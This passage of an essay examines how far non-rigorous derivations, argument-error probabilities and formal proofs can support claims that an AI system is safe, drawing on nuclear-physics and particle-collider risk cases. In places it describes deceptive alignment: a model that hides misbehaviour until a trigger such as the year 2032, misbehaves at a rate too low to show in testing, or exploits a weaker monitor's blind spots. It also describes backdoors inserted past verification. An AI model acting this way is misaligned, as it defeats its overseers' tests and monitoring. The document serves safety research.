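# Non-rigorous derivations as evidence that an AI system is safe

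## Safety claims, derivations and degrees of rigour

A derivation is a chain of reasoning from a description of a system to a claim about how the system behaves. Engineers derive the load at which a column will buckle, and physicists derive the pressure of a gas, from descriptions much simpler than real steel or real air. A derivation is non-rigorous if at least one step has neither a proof nor a proved limit on its error, as is the case in most such work. Researchers in AI safety have begun to write non-rigorous derivations about neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, to support claims about behaviour that nobody can observe directly.

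One possible safety claim is that an AI model produces a catastrophic output on fewer than one in a billion inputs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses the example of an engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. A suggestion is catastrophic if the action must never occur in the real world. Wu and Hilton (2024) state such claims formally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model M, a probability distribution D over inputs and a yes-or-no test C on outputs, the tail risk is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. The claim is that this probability is below 10⁻⁹.

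The obvious way to check a model's failure rate is to run it on randomly chosen inputs and count the failures. If the true rate is one in a billion, a million runs have a one in a thousand chance of showing any failures, and even a billion runs show none about 37% of the time. Wu and Hilton point out that once the rate falls well below 1/n, a count from n samples is almost always zero, whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts real test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while a deployed model handles billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a model with a failure rate of one in a billion would still produce about one catastrophic output daily.

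Pre-release evaluations have two problems besides size that more runs of the same tests would not fix. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that most of these evaluations are unrepresentative of real use and that models can generally recognise them as tests.

Extrapolation can estimate risk somewhat beyond the number of queries tested. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to elicit the bad behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest scores on a transformed scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. They report success across up to three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from a thousand tests to a billion inputs would span six.

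A derivation from the model's internals has no such limit in principle. The Alignment Research Center imagines a test C that flags an action only if it is extreme in all of 20 particular respects. Suppose analysts find the feature inside the model responsible for each respect, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred. Multiplying these probabilities gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, far too small to measure by sampling. But multiplying is valid only if the features are independent, which the analysts have not proved. If the features always activate together, the true probability is one in a hundred, 38 orders of magnitude higher.

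### What the claim is about

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula organised in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum, often the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights determine what the network computes, and they are learned rather than set by hand. Training by gradient descent starts from random weights, measures the average error on a batch of examples, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error.

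Generalization is how a network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Training reduces the average loss, so it does little to shape behavior on rare inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes the rare but highly undesirable outputs of language models to this.

A failure rate such as "one in a billion" also has no meaning until somebody specifies an input distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible input. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built explicit distributions over prompts and estimated how often twelve models produced extremely long outputs. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of distribution as well as with the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise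 current evaluations for ignoring that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can give a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Wu and Hilton remove this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word, and the claim above is easiest to read that way.

A model's rare failures may be deliberate. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training and tests because it pursues other aims and expects good behaviour to serve them. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Earlier tests would miss the misbehaviour unless they imitated 2032 convincingly, and gradient descent would have no error to correct. Since both an honest model and a deceptive one would be expected to test well, good results do little to distinguish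 them. The Alignment Research Center also describes a model that would not need to recognise tests, because it could misbehave with a constant probability, low enough that it never does so in training but high enough that it does in a much longer deployment.

The Center thinks derivation could also help here. A deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for real use, so it should fail more often in tests than an honest model. The difference may be far too small to detect by sampling but still large enough to estimate by derivation. The Center concedes that the estimate will miss any future input that the model knows of but the testers cannot construct.

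Claims of this kind matter because developers would use them in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) takes "acceptably" to mean that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe during the deployment window is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. If the window is a year at a billion queries a day, and every catastrophic output leads to a catastrophe, the failure rate per query would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is several hundred thousand times lower than one in a billion.

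### One small network, five degrees of rigour

Derivations differ in what justifies their steps, and the differences are easiest to see in a case small enough to check. Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The first layer computes h₁ = max(x₁, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂, 0), and the output is y = max(h₁ − h₂, 0). What is the mean of y?

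In a formal proof, every step follows by logic from stated assumptions. For this network, proving the mean of y takes a few lines. If x₁ is negative, y is zero. If x₁ is positive and x₂ negative, y equals x₁, and this case contributes 1/(2√(2π)) to the mean. If both are positive, y is the positive part of x₁ − x₂, and integrating in polar coordinates gives a contribution of (√2 − 1)/(2√(2π)). The mean is the sum of these contributions, 1/(2√π), or about 0.282.

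Most networks have no such formula, but an approximation with a proved error bound may still be possible. One method rounds each input to the nearest hundredth and adds up y over the resulting grid, weighting each point by its probability. Rounding moves each input by at most 0.005, and y never changes by more than the combined movement of the two inputs, so the result is within 0.01 of the true mean. Cutting the grid off at ±6 adds less than a millionth to the error. But the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With about 1,200 values per input, the grid has about 1.4 million points for this network and about 6 × 10³⁰ for one with ten inputs.

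An easier method is to treat h₁ − h₂ as if it followed a bell curve. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − 1/π, and a bell curve with those values makes the mean of y 0.329, which is 17% too high. Somebody who runs the network on a large sample will see 0.282, and can multiply the formula's result by 0.856 from then on. The corrected formula is an approximation justified by experiment alone, and it holds within a regime of validity, the range of conditions in which people have checked it. If the weight on h₂ changes from −1 to −2, the corrected formula gives 0.296, but the true mean is 0.247. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues are of this type. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests the straight line, but the case for trusting it is how well past forecasts have matched the results, and they underestimated the worst query's risk about a third of the time. Much of the physics-level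 theory of neural networks, which uses limits and averages, also rests on agreement with measurement.

If nobody has run the network, the figure of 0.329 is a heuristic estimate. It assumes by default that the difference has no structure beyond its mean and variance, and it stands until somebody points out structure that it ignored. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies the default of treating two quantities as unrelated until a reason for a relation appears. The same default would have applied to x₁ and x₂ if the description of the network had not mentioned how they are related. On learning that x₂ is a copy of x₁, we would revise the estimate from 0.329 to exactly zero, because h₁ and h₂ always cancel. The paper distinguishes a heuristic argument, which gives a reason why the answer should be right unless somebody has overlooked something,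 from a simulation, which gives only instances.

The last derivation, a verbal argument, wrongly concludes that the average output should be close to zero because the weights on h₁ and h₂ are +1 and −1, so the two cancel. It leaves out the effect of the final rectifier, which discards negative differences and keeps positive ones, and its wording gives no sign of the error.

For safety, the mean is an easier case than the tail. The bell-curve shortcut overestimates the mean, but it underestimates how often y exceeds 3, giving about one input in 7,000 when the true rate is about one in 1,200, nearly six times higher. A conservative approximation, one whose errors fall on the safe side, can therefore stop being conservative when the question changes. The direction of the error also varies between systems. In language models, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper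 Evaluation*, treating merely uncorrelated activations as independent mostly leads to overestimates of rare events.

Research on real networks often combines different degrees of rigour in one method. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tackle a larger version of the problem above with a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. For networks with random weights and polynomial functions in place of the rectifier, they prove how the error shrinks as the layers grow wider. For rectifier networks they measure the error, and at four hidden layers their best versions beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. They conjecture how the error grows with depth. They have no good guarantee for partly trained networks, and any model that would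 be deployed is trained.

### Validity, fit and the right property

Asking whether a derivation is rigorous can combine three separate questions. One is whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which is the only one of the three that a formal proof settles. In the verbal argument about cancelling weights, the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions.

The strength of a non-rigorous derivation as evidence also depends on whether its assumptions fit the system. The figure of 0.282 is certainly correct for independent inputs but wrong for copied ones. The Alignment Research Center gives a clearer example. Let h be a scrambled function that equals 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that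 models one layer at a time cannot represent how h(x) depends on x, so it treats the two results as separate coin flips and estimates the average output as 0.5 instead of 1. Each step is correct if the results are independent, but in this network they are identical. The Center counts this example as one of two reasons to think the layer-by-layer approach is fundamentally flawed.

The formal claim concerns C and D, and either can differ from what people care about. A proof about the wrong C or D may therefore be worth less than a rough derivation about the right one. By default, the Center pictures C as a weaker, trusted AI system that examines the stronger system's proposals. If the weaker system cannot recognise some catastrophic proposals, and the stronger one knows this, a dangerous model could have zero tail risk as measured by C. As for D, Eshra and colleagues say that readers should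 not take their probabilities as estimates of prevalence in deployment. Wu and Hilton's experiments concern single-word outputs on artificial text, which they call unrealistic because the worrying behaviours involve long outputs or plans carried out in the world.

Non-rigorous derivations about AI systems fall into three groups. Some describe training dynamics, meaning how the weights change under gradient descent, and might show that a given training method is unlikely to produce a model with hidden aims. Others concern generalization and might show that good behaviour on the training data extends to other inputs. A third group concerns internal structure, starting from the finished weights to derive what they compute and, in the most ambitious versions, how often the model fails. In all three groups, it is hard to judge how much a derivation with unproved steps should raise confidence that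 a system is safe, given that the optimization process that produced the system may have favoured the very cases the derivation's approximations miss.

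## How an argument's own chance of error limits the confidence it gives

A derivation that puts a model's failure rate at one in a billion may itself be wrong, and the chance of that is usually far larger than one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for how much this matters. Their subject was catastrophes that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, in particular the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. The experts' estimate is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), which also covers the case ¬A, in which the argument is unsound:

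P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a better calculation that cut the reported risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

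Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any value of P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound, is higher, so the correction raises the estimate. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 10% risk that becomes 10.001%.

The hardest term to estimate is P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument is unsound. For a derivation about an AI system, a natural choice is the risk we would assign without the derivation. If that risk is 3% and the derivation has a 10% chance of being unsound, the total risk is at least 0.3%, however small a failure rate the derivation gives. Getting the total below 0.1%, the example threshold of Clymer and colleagues, would require the chance that the derivation is unsound to be under about 1 in 30.

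### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts, each of which can fail. The theory is the general background, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to a particular case. For an asteroid's path, it specifies which planets to include and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters. The calculation then produces the number. If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are sound, and A means that the whole argument is sound, then P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C), assuming that calculation errors do not depend on the quality of the theory or the model.

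A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features precisely enough to answer the question. The bell-curve shortcut for the small network above is adequate for estimating the mean to within 20%, but not for estimating the tail.

To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where mistakes can kill and people try hard to avoid them, yet about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. They suppose that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of a mistake per simple calculation. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which roughly 11% of statistical results were flawed. Programming errors can stay hidden for years. For nine years, a standard Java search routine had a bug that appeared only on very large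 lists.

Errors of theory and model are harder to count, so Ord and colleagues look at retractions of published papers. In a large biomedical database, 6.3 of every 100,000 papers had been retracted. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction, although they allow that the hard sciences may do better. None of these rates comes from derivations about neural networks, and a young theory with few people checking it could easily have a higher error rate.

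The chance of error grows with the number of steps in an argument. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States used around 30 steps to put the chance of a particular disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times that bound. Proof-checking software can remove most algebra mistakes, though even formally verified programs have contained bugs, and it does not improve P(T) or P(M|T).

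### Two derivations from nuclear physics

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project had to consider whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller raised the worry at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. A bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and the energy released might make the surrounding air fuse too. Hans Bethe, head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the derivation in 1946, after the first test in July 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein says on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is unclear whether the physicists used exactly this reasoning before the test.

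The derivation compares the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy, since burning can spread only if the gain is faster. For the gain, the three physicists considered collisions between nuclei of nitrogen-14, the main component of air, and assumed that each fusion released up to 17.7 million electronvolts. They estimated the probability of fusion from the size of the nuclei, and in a second version allowed for the electrical repulsion between them, which makes fusion much rarer at low energies. For the loss, they calculated the energy that hot electrons emit as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature, though the margin narrowed as the temperature rose.

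The 1946 report's assumption about how readily nitrogen fuses was conservative. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to settle the question, and its experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a nuclear detonation.

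Conservative values protect against error in the quantities in a model, but not against processes that the model leaves out. The 1946 report conceded a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and it called for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". The report left out the reaction in which neutrons from nuclear explosions turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not matter for ignition, but choosing pessimistic values could not have revealed it. Wiescher told Advanced Science News, in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024), that during the early tests people did not know how reliable their models were, and that in hindsight the models were pretty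 good.

In the second case, the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders, according to *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013).

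Ord and colleagues use Castle Bravo as an example of a failed model. In their account, the designers understood the theory but neglected reactions of lithium-7, a fuel isotope, that supplied most of the energy. This explanation had appeared for decades in popular histories and Los Alamos's internal documents. But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say it is false. When they and their colleagues recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a check with Livermore's codes gave similar results. They speculate that the error lay elsewhere, perhaps in equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

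The prediction was still wrong by a factor of about two, so the example supports the general point. It also shows that people can accept an argument without checking the size of the effect it describes. Physicists had known little about lithium-7 before the test, and the accepted value for the relevant reaction rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. The explanation was plausible and pointed in the right direction, but the effect was too small. A verbal account of why a training method produces safe models could fail in the same way.

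### Whether the reasoning applies to everything

Ord presented the argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, shortly before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, switched on the Large Hadron Collider. Critics feared that its collisions might produce a black hole that would consume the Earth. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had worked on the safety analysis, was in the audience. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he objected: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose results people can correct later. When the reporter asked Ord whether he could think of another such case, he said no.

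Mangano was right that any argument can be flawed. But Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 was for the chance of a flaw, and the risk of disaster also depends on P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. *Reason* later printed a correction giving Ord's overall estimate of disaster as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, that range implies a P(X|¬A) between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous the collider would be if the safety report were wrong.

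The paper discusses a similar objection using the example of a dropped pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take reported risks at face value, a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ becomes about 10⁻⁷.

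*Reason*'s own reply was that cosmic rays have been producing such collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without visible disaster. I think this is the better objection because it lowers P(X|¬A) without depending on the details of CERN's report. It needs some care, since observers can exist only on planets that have survived, and the RHIC safety analysis had overlooked this. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the gap after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound of 10⁻¹² per year was lower than the original.

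Ord and colleagues show how strict the standard for a safety argument becomes when a disaster could kill everyone. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, with 6.5 billion people at risk, then the chance that the argument is flawed times the chance of disaster if it is, P(¬A) × P(X|¬A), must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't show that the risk was low enough, because even Ord's highest estimate implied a 99.99% chance that nothing would happen.

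A new AI model has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, because the system has not run billions of times in nature. There is also at least one plausible mechanism for harm, the deceptive alignment described above. Both facts raise P(X|¬A).

### How much a "safe" result is worth

The formula takes the chance of a flaw as given. Another way to weigh a derivation is by its likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is not. Suppose a certain kind of derivation gives the result "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones. A "safe" result then has a likelihood ratio of 95/20 = 4.75.

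In a hypothetical group of 10,000 systems, 300 (3%) are unsafe. The derivation gives the result "safe" for 9,215 of the 9,700 safe systems and for 60 of the 300 unsafe ones. Of the 9,275 systems that pass, 60 (about 0.65%) are unsafe. Equivalently, the odds of unsafe to safe start at 3 to 97, and a "safe" result divides them by 4.75.

To lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 3% to 0.1%, safe systems must pass about 31 times as often as unsafe ones. If safe systems pass 95% of the time, unsafe ones can pass only about 3% of the time. The chance of a flaw in the derivation limits this ratio too. Suppose that 10% of such derivations rest on a theory that does not fit the system, and that these give the result "safe" half the time, whether or not the system is safe. Then at least 5% of unsafe systems pass, and the ratio cannot exceed 20, even if every other derivation is perfect.

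To measure the ratio, researchers would need a collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and would have to apply the derivation to each system without seeing its label. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of unsafe systems pass would take about 97 unsafe systems with no false passes. No such collection exists for a new theory of neural networks. Researchers could train models to misbehave on purpose, but a derivation that catches planted faults may still miss those that arise by accident in training. Models that hide their aims are the worst cases and also the hardest to label. For most derivations, the figures of 95% and 20% would therefore be judgements, and a developer who wants to deploy has a reason to choose favourable figures.

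### What failure-free testing can show

In theory, testing has a known error rate. If a system fails independently with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so n failure-free trials give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A bound of one in a thousand takes three thousand failure-free trials, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion. Keeping annual risk to 0.1% would require a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per query, and showing this by testing would take about 10¹⁵ failure-free trials, or roughly 3,000 years at a billion queries a day.

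Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point in the 1990s about software that must be extremely dependable, such as aircraft flight controls required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They also showed that someone with no strong prior belief who has watched a program run for some time without failure should expect only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.

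Tests give strong evidence against frequent failures but little against rare ones. If 3,500 trials produce no failures, the likelihood ratio favoring a safe system over one that fails once in a thousand trials is about 33, enough to reduce a 3% risk to below 0.1%. For a system that fails once in a million trials, the ratio is only 1.004, so the same trials provide almost no evidence. For a deceptively aligned model that passes every trial, the ratio stays at 1 however many trials are run. Derivations are attractive in the last two cases, but nobody can check them there by sampling.

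### When a second argument helps

Ord and colleagues accept that the chance of error never disappears, but a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if both rely on one assumption with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the chance of failure by a factor of about ten instead of a thousand.

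A shared assumption also limits the likelihood ratio that several derivations can reach together. Two independent derivations, each with a ratio of 4.75, have a combined ratio of about 22.6, which cuts a 3% risk to about 0.14%. A third would cut it to 0.03%. But suppose that 10% of unsafe systems violate an assumption that all the derivations share, and that every derivation gives the result "safe" for those systems. Suppose also that each derivation alone still gives that result for 20% of all unsafe systems. Two derivations together then have a ratio of about 8, and the risk falls only to 0.38%. Adding more derivations that share the assumption cannot raise the ratio above 10, so the risk stays above 0.3%.

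Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how one safety argument replaced another in the debate over the LHC. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate by Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of that theory called it into question, and CERN commissioned new work. Each new argument was adopted only after the previous one had been challenged, so at any time people were relying on a single argument.

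The 2008 paper that followed, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, used several arguments at once. It argued first that black holes would decay, and second that any that did not decay would keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones on Earth. It also argued that any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. An error in the current understanding of black holes could undermine the first two arguments. The third relies much more on observation, so it adds more confidence than another theoretical argument for decay would.

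Arguments can also share authors. All five members of CERN's safety assessment group, including Mangano, worked in CERN's theory division. Johnson quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently and assigning a second team to argue that the risk is real.

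Two derivations that both treat the layers of a neural network as independent provide little more evidence than one if that assumption is the likely source of error. A derivation from the weights and a large set of tests share far fewer assumptions, since the tests do not depend on any theory of the network. Both may still use the test C to identify catastrophes, in which case both will miss any kind of catastrophe that C misses.

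## What a formal proof establishes and what it leaves open

Software that checks a formal proof step by step rules out one kind of error in a safety argument, the mistaken calculation. Some researchers think this is reason enough to insist on proof before anyone runs a very capable AI system. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that finding a proof may be extremely hard, but that checking one takes little computation and no system can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they do not trust at all.

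Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it satisfies a stated specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. They would extend this to physical machines, so that a DNA synthesiser would not process an order without a proof of safety. They think anything less will fail against a hostile system, because the attacker will very likely find a weakness wherever no proof exists.

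Their proposal would mostly replace today's AI systems rather than certify them. They expect the powerful systems that people deploy to be ordinary programs, since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the algorithms and write the proofs, and people would write the specifications with AI assistance.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the world model might be equations for how the grid responds to each action, and the specification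 might cap the yearly probability of a blackout.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a safety guarantee a formal proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing power grows. On any real computer, the estimate has an error that nobody has bounded, so it is a non-rigorous derivation.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part that would have developed specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann, now the programme's director, moves the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling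 and verification in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann also judges it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's money in 2026 therefore goes mainly towards proofs about software and control systems, which AI systems may write or attack, and much less towards a proof that a frontier model is safe.

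### What else has to be right

A proof supports a claim about the world only if the logic, the checker, the specification and the fit between the formal model and reality are all sound. The logic is the safest of these, because mathematicians have worked with the same few axioms for about a century. The checker is a program, so it can have bugs, though a small one is easier to inspect. Checkers don't detect mistakes in the specification or the fit, so the argument for a proved claim may still be wrong.

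Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system's developers had written machine-checked proofs that their code keeps copies of the same data consistent across several computers, even when machines crash or messages go missing. Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, with at least one in each system.

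None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, the intricate rules the computers follow to coordinate, which were the main subject of the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs among the 555 reported. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

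Eleven bugs were in unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. Verdi's server, for example, relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, so it crashed when only part of one arrived.

Three bugs were in the verification tools. One of IronFleet's tools stopped reading the verifier's output after a message that it had found no errors, so it missed the next message, which reported that the underlying prover had crashed. This fault made the tool accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. The fault was in a script around the checker, and Fonseca and colleagues found no critical bugs in the core that reasons about proofs.

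The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the part that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. In a payment system, that change could charge a customer twice. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and, unlike Fonseca and colleagues, did not take the guarantee to include "exactly once".

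Proofs can still make a whole system much safer. Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which formally verified components withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.

### Proofs about neural networks

Most proofs about neural networks come from automatic tools, which researchers compare in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on eleven teams' entries. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is local robustness, which means that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

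The basic method is to track the range of values that each part of the network can take. In the earlier small network with output y = max(h₁ − h₂, 0), if both inputs equal the same number x between 0.9 and 1.1, then h₁ and h₂ both lie in that range. Their difference is therefore at most 0.2, so the tool has proved that y ≤ 0.2. The true value for copied inputs is zero, so the bound is loose but correct, whereas the bell-curve estimate was wrong.

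Tools can tighten the bound by splitting the input range into cases. With 20 equal pieces, x varies by only 0.01 in each, and the tool proves that y ≤ 0.01. But the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as with the grid. A better method keeps a formula for each value as well as a range. Here h₁ = x and h₂ = x, so their difference is exactly zero and no splitting is necessary. The tool that won in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear formulas of this kind with splitting. When a rectifier's input can be either positive or negative, no exact linear formula exists, so the tool uses looser bounds, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

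This limits the size of network the tools can handle. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of hidden malicious behaviour in networks, verifiers for such behaviour run out of time or give uselessly loose bounds on networks with more than roughly ten million parameters. All contemporary large language models are far larger. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

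The properties proved are also narrower than a claim about tail risk, which concerns the whole input distribution. A proof of local robustness, for example, covers only the neighbourhood of one image.

Even at this scale, a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In earlier competitions the organisers allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly exceeded a problem's limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could return an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules check inputs exactly and allow a difference of 10⁻⁴ in outputs, but Ladner and colleagues say that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. The survey describes a more serious case in which an attacker's compiler, the program that turns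 a network into executable code, inserts malicious behaviour after somebody has proved the original network clean.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves results about a model's behaviour on all its inputs. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could prove each model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. The number of runs needed grows 64-fold with each extra number, reaching about 10¹⁸ for ten numbers.

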